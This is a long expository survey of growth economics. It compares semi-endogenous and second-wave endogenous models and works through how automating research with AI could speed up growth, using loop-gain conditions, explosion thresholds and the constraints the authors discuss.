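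No country can split its products in half forever or retrain its researchers overnight, so the infinity itself is not the point. A finite version of the same experiment is almost as striking. Trammell (2026), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, calculates that permanently shrinking the range of products to what it was in early modern times would, on standard assumptions, be worth about as much as making everyone a hundred times richer. ("Schumpeterian" refers to Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who described how new products destroy old ones.)

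In the models, firms would not do research on existing products by themselves, because an entrepreneur earns a monopoly by inventing a new product, not by improving somebody else's. But a government, a large firm or a charity could have paid for this research at any time. If the gain were anywhere near a hundredfold, it is hard to believe that nobody would have found even a small part of it.

The obvious weak point in Trammell's argument is its assumption that old products can replace new ones. Nobody today would accept unlimited candles and horse carts in exchange for antibiotics. If people tire of having more of the same goods, going back to the early modern range would be a disaster. Trammell thinks this possibility creates a new difficulty for second-wave theorists. As people got richer, they would give up more of their existing goods for a slightly wider choice, so the same percentage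 increase in variety would add more and more to measured growth. To keep growth steady, these theorists would have to assume something that exactly offsets this, such as people starting out worse at making each new product than the last. Jones had objected to this kind of fine-tuning.

### What it takes to escape

Ordinary diminishing returns do not remove the problem. When λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers on a product raises its rate of improvement by only 41%. Each further halving of the product range still makes up for its initial loss sooner than the last, so an infinite series of halvings finishes by a finite date. To remove the problem, returns would have to diminish so severely that adding researchers to a product soon did almost nothing.

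According to Trammell, only Young's 1998 model has returns of that kind. In it, a firm must invest a certain amount of labour to make its product at all. Beyond that, each doubling of labour increases the next version's improvement by the same fixed amount, so adding ten such amounts takes 1,024 times as much labour. Concentrating researchers on fewer products therefore soon stops being worthwhile. Aghion and colleagues, who thank Trammell for pointing out the problem, cap how fast any product can improve. The cap must be higher than the rate firms choose in the market, so that it doesn't change the model's ordinary predictions, but low enough that concentrating all researchers on a few products gains nothing.

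Some such limit is plausible. Trammell doubts that any team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. But the models need severely diminishing returns, a much stronger assumption that he regards as empirically questionable. This assumption also makes the second-wave models' explanation largely unnecessary. In those models, more researchers do not produce faster growth because the extra researchers spread out over more products. If extra researchers would have done almost nothing for the existing products anyway, growth would not have accelerated even without the spreading.

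This is the most serious objection to the second-wave models so far, because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of φ. It does depend on the models' standard assumption about how much people value variety, and a different assumption would change the hundredfold figure. Trammell concludes only that the growing number of products is not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate. He thinks rising difficulty explains most of the fall in progress per researcher, but not necessarily all of it, because many growth theorists accept the second-wave account. He gives their number slightly less weight because economists who think Jones solved the problem in 1995 have less reason to write papers about it.

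Dinopoulos and Constantinos Syropoulos proposed another explanation in 2007, that firms in a larger economy spend more on protecting their monopolies, which uses up the extra research capacity. Patrick Collison, who helped start the "progress studies" movement, has suggested that red tape and changes in culture have made researchers less productive. If he is right, research productivity could have fallen without good ideas becoming harder to find.

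### Combining the two mechanisms

Ideas could get harder to find within each product line while new products sustain growth overall. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a product's maker runs out of ideas altogether at a random moment, on average a little over four years after the product appears. The product then falls behind and eventually disappears, while new firms bring in products with room for improvement. Film cameras, for example, developed from simple boxes into sophisticated single-lens reflex models until there was little left to improve. Digital cameras then created room for improvement in sensors, image processing and software. Evidence that research productivity falls within one technology, such as that collected by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and their co-authors, therefore does not by itself rule out the fully endogenous view.

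This depends on the quality at which a new product starts. The model assumes that it starts at a fixed fraction of the current average quality, about 87%, so every new product benefits from all the progress made on the old ones. If it started at a fixed absolute quality instead, the improvements would be lost whenever a product disappeared, leaving only the gain from variety, and growth would be semi-endogenous. The model therefore still assumes that φ equals 1, but for the starting quality of new products instead of the improvement of old ones. Later generations of American factories have started out more productive than earlier ones, which is some evidence for this assumption but doesn't show that starting quality rises in exact proportion to average quality.

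Cozzi (2023), in *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?*, asks which mechanism dominates in the long run if the growth rate depends on both. The semi-endogenous part, as in Jones's model, rises with the number of researchers and falls as technology improves. The fully endogenous part depends only on the share of people who do research. Cozzi shows that the answer depends on whether growth would stop without the semi-endogenous part.

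If it would, as when the growth rate is the product of the two parts, steady growth is always semi-endogenous. The research share cannot rise forever, so the second part settles at a constant value. Growth can then be steady only if the first part is also constant, which requires technology to grow at Jones's rate, λn/(1 − φ). Policy does not affect that rate, even though both parts matter. Adding a third, still unknown source of growth does not change this result.

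If growth would continue without the first part, as when the two parts add up, the answer depends on population growth. Suppose that the second part alone would give 1% growth, λ is 1 and φ is 0.5. If the population grows by 1% a year, growth settles at Jones's rate of 2%. If the population grows by 0.3%, Jones's rate is only 0.6%, so the first part's contribution shrinks toward zero and growth settles at 1%, which policy can change. The two rates are equal when the population grows by 0.5% a year. At φ = −2, they would be equal at 3%, which is faster than the world's population has ever grown, so long-run growth would be fully endogenous however much harder ideas had become to find.

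Cozzi offers a test to decide between the two cases. If fewer researchers always mean fewer new ideas, growth requires the first part and is semi-endogenous in the long run. "Always" includes the far future. When the two parts are added together, halving the number of researchers also reduces the flow of ideas today, and the loss becomes negligible only after a great deal of further progress. So observing that a cut in research slows discovery now cannot settle the question.

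## What automated research does if ideas get harder to find

In a semi-endogenous economy, lasting growth requires research effort to keep rising, and until now most of the extra effort has come from people. For most of history, better technology supported a larger population, and a larger population found more ideas. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses this feedback loop to explain why world output grew faster and faster over the past 10,000 years. The loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children.

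Machines that do research could restore the economic feedback loop. Better technology raises output, part of that output pays for more machines, and those machines do research that improves technology again. Growth accelerates if the extra machines more than make up for the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

### Adding machines to the model

The model needs one equation for goods and one for research input:

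output = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

R = K^a · L^(1−a)

K is capital, meaning machines, computers and buildings, and L is the number of people. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, roughly one third in rich countries today. It is unrelated to the α in Romer's model. The exponent a is the automated share of research, which ranges from 0 (only people do research) to 1 (only machines do). Research uses fixed fractions of K and L.

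These equations assume that tasks can easily replace one another. If machines do half of the research tasks, doubling the number of machines always raises research input by 41%, however few people are left to do the other half. If tasks are weak links, so that the slowest one limits the total, the effects are much smaller.

The long-run growth rate takes three steps to derive. If people invest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output. Solving the goods equation then gives

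growth of income per person = growth of technology ÷ (1 − α)

With α at one third, 1% growth in technology produces 1.5% growth in income, because a richer economy also builds more machines per person. Next, research input grows at the population growth rate n plus a times the growth of income per person. Finally, as in Jones's model, the rise in research input has to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas:

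(1 − φ) × growth of technology = λ × (n + a × growth of technology ÷ (1 − α))

Collecting the terms gives

growth of technology = λn ÷ (1 − φ − λa/(1 − α))

Without automation, a is 0 and the growth rate is Jones's, λn/(1 − φ). Automating research makes the denominator smaller and growth faster. If the denominator falls to exactly zero, a growing population makes the growth rate rise without bound. If it falls below zero, technology reaches infinity at a finite date even if the population is constant.

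The table shows long-run growth in income per person, with α at one third, λ at 1 and a population that grows by 1% a year:

| φ | Returns to research, r | No research automated | Half automated | Two thirds automated | All automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/3 | 0.5% | 0.67% | 0.75% | 1% |
| −1 | 1/2 | 0.75% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5% | 6% | Explosive | Explosive |

If φ is −2, roughly Jones's value for the US economy, automating all research only doubles long-run growth, from 0.5% to 1% a year. That is still half the recent 2% rate, because the temporary sources behind that rate will have run out by then. If φ is 0, automating two thirds of research is enough for a growth explosion.

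### Why the effect is so uneven

Following a single improvement around the loop shows where the doubling comes from. Suppose φ is −2, machines do all the research, and technology improves by 1%. The economy eventually builds 1.5% more machines. These do 1.5% more research, which raises technology by a further 0.5%, because r is one third. That 0.5% leads to another 0.25%, and so on, until the original 1% has become 2%. The size of each round relative to the one before is

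loop gain = r × a ÷ (1 − α)

and growth is 1/(1 − loop gain) times what it would be without automation. A loop gain of one half therefore doubles growth, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1 the rounds stop shrinking, and growth is explosive.

Modest differences in r matter a lot once machines do the research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that r for the whole economy is about 3/5 instead of 1/3. Ekerdt and Wu argue that research has drawn in less able people as it has expanded, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. AI systems would avoid this, since a developer can run many copies of the best one. With r at 3/5 and λ at 1, automating all research would raise long-run income growth from 0.9% to 9% a year. The threshold for a growth explosion is an r of 2/3 when α is 1/3.

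The loop is weaker if goods production uses no machines. Trammell and Korinek work through this case, in which output depends only on technology and labour. With r at one third, automating research raises technology growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate.

### Automating the production of goods as well

The cases so far assume that machines take over research while people keep two thirds of the weight in goods production. If machines also take over more of the work of producing goods, their weight, α, rises. With research fully automated, φ at −2 and a population growing by 1% a year, long-run income growth is 2% when α is one half and 5% when it is 0.6. Growth becomes explosive when α reaches two thirds.

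Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, state the condition for full automation of research in its simplest form:

r + α > 1

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and their co-authors estimate that r is about 0.32 for the US economy, so α has to exceed 0.68 for growth to be explosive. If AI and robots could do everything people do, α should be close to 1, because doubling the number of factories, machines and AI workers should double output. Even a little technological progress would then produce explosive growth unless diminishing returns to research were extremely severe.

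Land, energy and minerals are the exception, because nobody can replicate them. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources account for less than 5% of income, so full automation could still raise α to about 0.95. They also consider the possibility that resources become a tighter limit as output grows, in which case acceleration ends when the resource share is large enough to reverse the inequality. If r is one third, that would happen only once resources accounted for about a third of all income, and by then the economy would have grown enormously.

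If machines produce all goods but people still do all the research, growth also accelerates, though less sharply. Output is then A·K, so the growth that comes from reinvesting output in machines is proportional to A. Suppose reinvestment alone gives 10% growth and technology improves by 1% a year. After 70 years, technology has about doubled, so reinvestment gives about 20% growth. Growth accelerates this way however low φ is, as long as a growing number of researchers keeps technology improving at some steady rate.

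Erdil and Besiroglu also ask what would happen if technology did not improve at all. The economy could still grow by investing in more machines and more AI workers. They estimate that hardware to match one human worker would cost about $15,000, based on a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that price, an economy that saves 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. If the hardware wore out at 30% a year, the economy would have to save about 40% to grow that fast.

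The estimate is fragile, because 30% growth would be unlikely at those prices if the brain performed ten times as many operations as assumed. It also leaves out the cost of robots. But the price of computing has been halving roughly every two and a half years, so the calculation becomes more favourable to such growth over time.

### The proof of the explosion condition

The condition that the loop gain must exceed 1 comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Following a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, they interpret α and *a* as the shares of tasks that machines do. Their most surprising result is that an explosion does not require complete automation. If φ is one half and λ is 1, automating half of goods production and half of research gives a loop gain of 2. With φ at −2, the same amount of automation gives a gain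 of one third.

The condition is correct, but Philip Trammell noticed that the last step of the published proof fails, and he supplied a correct proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) then gave a shorter one, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced in December 2025 when Jones gave it the problem.

The shorter proof rewrites both quantities so that neither slows its own growth. Let x = K^(1−α) and z = A^(1−φ). Leaving aside wear and tear on machines,

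yearly rise in x = constant × z^p, where p = 1/(1 − φ)

yearly rise in z = constant × x^q, where q = λa/(1 − α)

Each quantity now feeds only the other, and p × q is the loop gain. If p × q is above 1, z eventually grows at least as fast as a constant times z raised to a power above 1. Any quantity that does this reaches infinity at a finite date, for the same reason that technology does when φ is above 1 in the plain idea production function. Wear and tear does not change the threshold, because it destroys a fixed proportion of the machines each year, and growth that keeps speeding up eventually outpaces any fixed rate of loss.

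### How long the acceleration would take

Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, calls growth "explosive" when world output grows more than 30% a year, not whenever the growth rate keeps rising. An economy's growth rate can keep rising and still take a very long time to reach 30%.

In the example with φ at 0 and all research automated, suppose technology is growing by 1% a year when the machines take over. If they initially do as much research as the people they replace, the mathematical explosion is at least 110 years away. If they immediately do ten times as much, technology growth jumps to 10% and the minimum falls to about 18 years. The long-run rates in the table can be just as far off. With r at 3/5, for instance, technology growth would take at least 80 years to double, unless research effort jumped at the start.

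Progress in the first few decades therefore depends mostly on how many machine researchers become available at once. Trammell and Korinek suppose that AI software becomes as capable and efficient as the human brain. The Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could then run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. The combined computing capacity of these chips had been doubling about every ten months for six years. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US output, so research effort could multiply many times before a shortage of people to build chips limited it.

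Even a low r gives fast growth while such a build-up lasts. If the world's total research effort doubled every ten months and r were one third, technology would grow by nearly 30% a year. This is an upper-end illustration because it assumes that laboratories, clinical trials and other research inputs would expand just as fast. With a loop gain below 1, the burst would end once research effort stopped growing so quickly. But Trammell and Korinek point out that a temporary burst could have permanent effects if it led to earlier development of machines that automate goods production. That would raise α, and the economy might cross the threshold before the burst ended.

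### Whether ideas get harder to find for machines too

The estimates of r come from human research, and there are reasons to expect r to be different for AI. Some of these reasons concern λ, which is low when researchers duplicate one another's work. Human researchers have separate brains and exchange information slowly, so spending more on research mostly means hiring more people. More spending on AI can buy a larger system that works as a unit. Trammell and Korinek compare this to the gain from letting people gather in cities and laboratories instead of keeping each on a separate farm.

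Other reasons concern φ. Scientists may need ever longer training to reach the frontier because there is more to learn. An AI system that can absorb far more of existing knowledge would be less affected. Ajay Agrawal and two co-authors made a related point in 2019. If new ideas come from combining old ones, they may become harder to find partly because nobody can hold many ideas in mind at once, and larger AI models could process larger combinations.

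But the easy discoveries may already have been made, and that would affect machines as much as people. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, and say AI may help the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". In Kortum's model of research as random search, a smarter researcher might choose better draws, which would amount to more research effort per day, but finding better techniques would still get harder as techniques improved.

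So r is probably higher for machines than for people, but how much higher depends on why ideas have been getting harder to find. Economy-wide data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Fully automating research would double growth if r is one third and make growth explosive if r is two thirds, so this uncertainty is large enough to change the answer.

### The loop inside AI software

The economic loop is slow because it requires building machines. The software loop needs no new machines, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s that machines designing better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

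Let A now be the quality of AI software and C a fixed stock of chips, and suppose that twice-as-good software runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Research input is then R = A·C, and the idea production function gives

growth rate of software = δ · C^λ · A^(λ+φ−1)

Progress speeds up if the exponent on A is positive, which means that λ is greater than 1 − φ. This is where Chan and colleagues' threshold comes from:

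r > 1

Each doubling of the software doubles the number of researchers but also makes the next doubling harder. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and λ is 1. If φ is 0.5, so r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three and a half years in total. If r is exactly 1, the software doubles every year. If φ is −0.5, so r is two thirds, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the first five take about 11 years.

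The threshold is higher than the two thirds needed for the economic loop because this loop has no investment to amplify each improvement. If r is below 1, software still benefits from new chips. When the chip stock grows at a constant rate, software growth settles at r/(1 − r) times that rate, or three times for an r of 0.75. Trammell and Korinek interpret existing estimates as suggesting that r is above 1 for AI software, before allowing for research inputs other than researchers.

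Trammell and Korinek note that much technical progress comes from using a technology and seeing what goes wrong. AI models, for example, have improved by learning from text on the internet, and further improvement may need data on what people learn at work. If research runs short of such data, a million more AI researchers on the same chips would add little. Progress would then depend on how fast the economy generates information, so it would again be limited by the slower economic loop.

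An explosion in software would also not necessarily cause one in the economy. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical, and assume that only cognitive tasks can improve without limit. If physical work is essential, superhuman software raises output by only a limited amount. Output explodes only if the software also speeds up research that improves physical tasks, such as designing better robots or power stations, and that research meets no hard physical limit.

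### Several technologies that improve one another

The two loops would run at the same time. Better chips would run more AI researchers, who would improve software, chip design and other technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds a semi-endogenous model with several such research sectors, and ideas get harder to find in all of them. In this model, growth is explosive if the technological loops between sectors and the economic loop through investment are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

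Software and chip design alone show how the loops add up. Let AI do the same share f of research in both, and let the number of AI researchers be the quality of the software times the efficiency of the chips. If there are 1% more AI researchers, research input rises by f percent in each sector. Software then improves by f times its own r, and chips by f times theirs. The number of AI researchers therefore keeps accelerating if

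f × (r for software + r for chips) > 1

For chips, r may be high. Trammell and Korinek point out that chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it, which implies an r of about 5 if chip designers got no help from other industries. With r at 1 for software, the threshold for f would be one sixth, or 17%. If progress in other industries explains much of the improvement and r for chips is 2, the threshold rises to a third. Neither sector needs full automation in either case, because each improvement helps research in both.

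The full model also includes the economic loop, and its thresholds are even lower. In a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four economists put the threshold at 13% of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Growth rises steeply between 8% and 13% because, as in the simple loop, it depends on how far the gain is from 1. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

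In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. They also warn that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to get there. As in the simple model, we can't tell much about when this would happen just from knowing that an economy has crossed the threshold.

The low thresholds rest on the same assumption as the equations at the start of this section, that plentiful output on some tasks can always make up for scarce output on others. Suppose that AI does 13% of the tasks in drug development and that the rest include testing on patients. The assumption then implies that enough AI work on the 13% could raise total output without limit even with no more patients in trials, which few people who have worked on a drug would believe.

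History also counts against the assumption. Aghion and colleagues note that in Zeira's model, automation should have raised both the growth rate and the share of income going to the owners of machines. Machines have been taking over work since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth and the income shares stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One possible explanation is that people kept inventing new tasks for workers while machines took over the old ones. Another is that the tasks not yet automated held output back, which the assumption rules out.

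Davidson and his co-authors accept that such bottlenecks are important. Bottlenecks make each additional AI worker less useful than the last, so growth trails off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. Davidson and his co-authors show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The 13% figure is therefore best read as the threshold under the most favourable assumption about substitution. The warning that chip and software research matter most depends less on that assumption.

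### What else could stop the loop

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, many of which are not quantified. Natural resources, or customers' preference for goods and services made by people, may eventually limit growth. But such a limit rules out growth of 30% a year only if it binds soon, and few critics have calculated when it would.

Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from work such as medicine and law, or interpret copyright so strictly that developers lack training data. Training advanced AI currently takes large data centres, which are easy to find. But the restrictions would have to hold across the world for decades, while the cost of training falls and the gains from breaking them grow. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers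 from exporting machines, but smugglers still took out workers, machines and blueprints. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, and they think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth.

The comparison with Britain is weaker than it looks, because Britain was keeping its machines from rivals who badly wanted them, while a country that slows AI down for fear of an accident might find that its rivals share the fear. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this, noting that large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten governments into acting.

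Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report that Davidson had given it a probability of about 30%, if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both figures are judgements, not model outputs. Erdil and Besiroglu trust the semi-endogenous account partly because it also fits the long acceleration before the twentieth century and the slowdown in world growth as population growth fell. They still caution that nobody has tested these equations at growth rates anywhere near 30%.

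## What automated research does in fully endogenous models

Semi-endogenous models have thresholds because research done by machines has to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. When φ is 1, ideas don't get harder to find, but forecasts from fully endogenous models with automated research still range from no change in the growth rate to infinite output within a few decades. The outcome depends on whether the number of AI researchers keeps rising and on how they divide their work among products.

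### A fixed number of AI researchers

In the first fully endogenous models, the growth rate of technology is δ·R^λ, whatever the level of technology. Suppose AI systems double the world's research effort overnight and their number never changes afterwards. With λ at 1, growth doubles from 2% to 4% and stays there. After 50 years, people are about 2.6 times as rich as they would otherwise be, and the gap keeps widening. A semi-endogenous economy with φ at −2 gets the same jump to 4%, but growth then drifts back to 2%.

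The same contrast appears when only some research is automated. In their chapter on AI and growth, Aghion and colleagues model a one-time automation of some research tasks and assume that the tasks are weak links, so that a shortfall in one limits the whole. If research needs every task in fixed proportion and machines take over half of them, human researchers can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. This permanently doubles the growth rate if φ is 1, but if φ is lower, it raises only the level of technology in the long run.

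If machines kept taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the amount of research done by a fixed number of people would grow exponentially. With φ = 1, the growth rate would then grow exponentially too.

### Research effort that grows with output

Growth also accelerates if people spend part of a rising output on more machines for research. Take the equations from the previous section, with a constant population, α at one third and λ at 1. If capital keeps pace with output, a 1% rise in income raises research effort by *a* percent, where *a* is the automated share of research. Because growth is proportional to research effort, the growth rate rises by *a* percent too. An economy that starts with income growth of g₀ therefore has

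income growth after t years = g₀ ÷ (1 − a·g₀·t)

and reaches infinity after 1/(a·g₀) years. With growth starting at 2%, this gives:

| Share of research automated | Growth after 25 years | Growth after 40 years | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 10% | 50 |
| Half | 2.7% | 3.3% | 100 |
| A tenth | 2.1% | 2.2% | 500 |

In fully endogenous models, automating any share of research, however small, makes growth accelerate and eventually become infinite. If the share is a tenth, though, economists could hardly detect the acceleration in the first 40 years.

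These dates are too early unless people save an ever larger share of their income, because capital otherwise falls behind output as growth speeds up. If they save a constant share and machines never wear out, output under full automation takes nearly 90 years to reach infinity instead of 50. That falls to about 20 years if the machines immediately do ten times as much research as the people they replace.

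The larger problem is that these models also predict that adding human researchers should have made growth faster, but American research employment rose fivefold and growth did not speed up. Since the last century contradicts the model behind the 50-year figure, there is little reason to trust that figure unless something that held back human researchers does not hold back machines. Second-wave models suggest what that constraint might be.

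### Where the extra researchers go

In second-wave models, extra researchers do not speed up growth because they spread out over more products. AI researchers might not spread out this way, because the models tie the number of products to the number of people needed to staff firms. If AI does only research and each product still needs human staff, a constant population supports a constant number of products. All the extra research then goes into existing products, and the economy behaves like the first models, including the 50 years to infinity.

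If AI systems can also set up and run new firms, the number of products can grow in step with the number of researchers. Each product then improves no faster than before, and people gain only from having more to choose from. That gain still feeds back, since greater variety raises income and pays for more AI researchers. The loop gain has the same form as in the semi-endogenous economy, with the gain from variety, v, in place of the returns to research:

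loop gain = v × a ÷ (1 − α)

When v and α are both one third, fully automating research gives a loop gain of one half and doubles long-run growth. Automating more of the economy can do less for growth, at least up to a point, because new firms absorb researchers who would otherwise have improved existing products.

### If each product has a speed limit

In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell asks what automation would do if the second-wave theorists were right. The answer depends on how they explain the hundredfold gain that countries apparently could have made by concentrating research on fewer products.

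One explanation is that research on a single product has severely diminishing returns. Trammell notes that progress in Young's model follows the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. Suppose each version of a product is now 20% better than the last, and every doubling of research adds ten percentage points to that improvement. A thousand times as much research would make the next version 120% better and growth a little over four times as fast. A million times as much would make growth about six times as fast.

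Trammell also considers the extreme case, in which the cost of making a given product can fall only so fast, however many people or machines work on reducing it. Automating research can then raise growth only as far as this limit. If machines also do all the production, output still accelerates, because robots build more robots and rising efficiency lets each of them build faster. If the number of robots initially grows by 10% a year and the limit is 5% a year, the number grows by 20% a year after 14 years, 40% after 28 and 80% after 42.

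Economists call this double-exponential growth, and it is a Type I explosion because output stays finite at every date. Ord shows that double-exponential growth also arises when the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the technology level, so that each tenfold improvement in technology adds the same number of percentage points to the growth rate. If the growth rate were proportional to the square of that logarithm, technology would reach infinity at a finite date.

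Trammell says that output would grow "at best double-exponentially" under a speed limit, and that the growth rate might rise relatively slowly. That leaves out the gain from variety. If a wider range of products also makes robots easier to build, doubling the number of robots doubles the number of products the economy can support and more than doubles the number of new robots it builds. Output would then become infinite at a finite date even if no single product ever improved. So the speed limit rules out an explosion only if variety does little to make robots easier to build.

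### If people have spread their research badly

The other possibility is that the hundredfold gain was available but people failed to achieve it, because the need for a patent or a trade secret led inventors to spend their time recreating what already existed. In that case, AI researchers who coordinated well enough to work on a narrow range of products could bring about hyperbolic growth. Trammell points out that they would not need to outnumber or be smarter than the human researchers of several generations ago, or be able to build anything.

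He finds this much less plausible than severely diminishing returns. AI would contribute only coordination, and AI researchers would not coordinate just because they are AI. If rival firms owned them, each firm would still want its own product to sell, so the gain would require a common owner or public funding.

It would also be smaller if people value variety for its own sake. Some products may exist because customers want something unique, and those customers would lose more if research were concentrated. Trammell doubts that this is the main reason there are so many products, since pencils also come in many brands and few people choose a pencil to express themselves.

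### How automation can leave growth steady

Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries without any lasting acceleration of growth in the richest countries. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Benjamin Jones and Liu, 2024) explains how this could happen. In its framework, machines take over more tasks and also become more productive, and the two together can produce balanced growth.

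A simplified example shows how automation and better machines can offset each other. Suppose the economy needs every task in fixed proportion, and machines go from doing 40% of the tasks to doing 50%. People then divide their time among 50% of the tasks instead of 60%, so each of those tasks gets 20% more work and total output can rise by 20%. Machines must also do 20% more work on each task, and they have 25% more tasks, so they must do 50% more work in total. If the number of machines rises by 20%, each machine must be 25% better for output and capital to grow at the same rate. Output would be limited by people's tasks if only the machines improved, and by the machines' tasks if only automation increased.

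Aghion and colleagues had considered an exact match of this kind and thought it unlikely in practice, though they knew of a model in which people would choose something similar. Jones and Liu use their framework to explain several other puzzles, such as why computers have had so little effect on overall growth.

The balance lasts only while people still have tasks to concentrate on. Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages will eventually end it, provided that machines able to do all work can be built at some cost. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $1 million a year and a worker earns $50,000. If wages grow by 2% a year, the robot becomes cheaper than the worker after about 150 years, even if the price of robots never falls. From then on the economy can grow by building more robots, and growth accelerates.

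### AI as an aid to human researchers

AI may also help people discover things without replacing them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) study only this case, because they regard AI that could do all human work as science fiction. Their three models produce collapse, steady growth or explosive growth, depending on the assumptions.

In one of the models, AI raises λ, for example by helping researchers rule out dead ends. As AI improves, a 1% change in the number of researchers has a larger and larger effect on the flow of ideas. Growth therefore rises without bound if the number of researchers grows, collapses if it shrinks, and can be steady only if it stays constant.

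Another model has two kinds of ideas, AI algorithms and all other technology, and progress in each multiplies the effort of researchers in the other. Growth explodes if the product of the returns to research in the two fields exceeds 1. Almeida and colleagues set λ at 0.8 and take φ from Bloom and his co-authors' estimates. They use −2.1 for other technology and 0.6 for AI, the latter based on semiconductors as a proxy for algorithms. The returns to research are then 0.26 for other technology and 2 for AI, and their product is about 0.5. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, other technology improves by 1.6% a year and AI by 5.2%.

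If the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, the paper reports the same figures with a minus sign. That cannot be literally right, because the equations never remove ideas. Growth would instead fade to zero, as in Jones's model of a shrinking population.

Almeida and colleagues conclude that an explosion needs specific and perhaps unlikely parameter values. In this model, though, raising φ for AI from 0.6 to about 0.8 is enough, which is not a large change for a number borrowed from another industry. The long-run rates are also a poor guide to this century. In a simulation with official projections of the US population, AI knowledge grows explosively for about ten years and then slows, but at the end of the period it is still growing by 9% a year, and ordinary technology by 2.6%.

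The remaining model has AI help researchers to find and combine what others have already discovered. The exponent φ is then no longer fixed, and becomes

φ = ln(c + stock of AI ideas ÷ stock of other ideas)

where c is an arbitrary constant. As AI ideas accumulate, the economy can pass from ideas getting harder to find into the fully endogenous case. With c at 0, φ reaches 1 when the stock of AI ideas is about 2.7 times the stock of others. The paper's starting ratio is about one to 40, so AI ideas would have to multiply more than a hundredfold relative to the rest. They may never get that far, since φ stops rising once both stocks grow at the same rate. Almeida and colleagues accept that the model alone cannot settle which case the economy ends up in.

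Their overall conclusion that an explosion is not imminent depends heavily on the assumption that AI multiplies human effort but never replaces it. Under that assumption, which was easier to defend in January 2024 than it is now, population growth still determines long-run growth.

Automating more research may not always speed it up. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), researchers make discoveries by combining existing ideas and choose how far apart those ideas are. As AI does more research tasks, it becomes better at combining ideas, and knowledge at first grows faster. But researchers also choose ideas that are closer together, and beyond a certain level of automation the loss from doing so outweighs the gain. The turning point comes from a simulation, and the model's steady growth relies on the price of AI rising in line with wages, which is hard to reconcile with the falling price of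 computing.

### The forecasts compared

In the table, a is the automated share of research, and the last two columns assume that tasks can easily replace one another.

| Model | One-off rise in research effort | Research effort that grows with output | Machines do all research and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous (φ below 1) | Faster growth for a while, then the old rate | Long-run growth multiplied by 1/(1 − loop gain); explosive if the gain is above 1 | Explosive if r + α is above 1 |
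| First fully endogenous models, or second-wave with a fixed number of products | Permanently higher constant rate | Infinity at a finite date for any a above 0 | Infinity at a finite date |
| Second-wave, with AI researchers spread over new products | More variety, same growth rate | Faster constant growth if v·a/(1 − α) is below 1 | Rising without bound; infinity at a finite date if variety helps to build machines |
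| Second-wave, with a speed limit on each product | Higher constant rate, up to the limit | Constant growth once products improve at the limit | At most double-exponential, leaving variety aside |
| Second-wave, with research concentrated on ever fewer products and no speed limit | Infinity at a finite date, even without the rise in effort | The same, sooner | The same, sooner |

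## Is research productivity falling in individual technologies?

Semi-endogenous and second-wave models can both explain why more research has not made the American economy grow faster, but they make different predictions about a single product. If φ is 1 within each product line, a team of constant size should improve a product by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the team's progress should slow, and keeping up the pace should take more and more researchers.

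In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it, in computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. They found it falling in almost every case. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

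### How they counted research and progress

Bloom and colleagues measure the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers in the same year. If a laboratory's budget and wages both double, it can hire no more people than before, so the measure doesn't rise. The measure also partly accounts for talent, because when a firm hires less able researchers at lower pay, its spending rises by less than its headcount, and so does its measured research effort.

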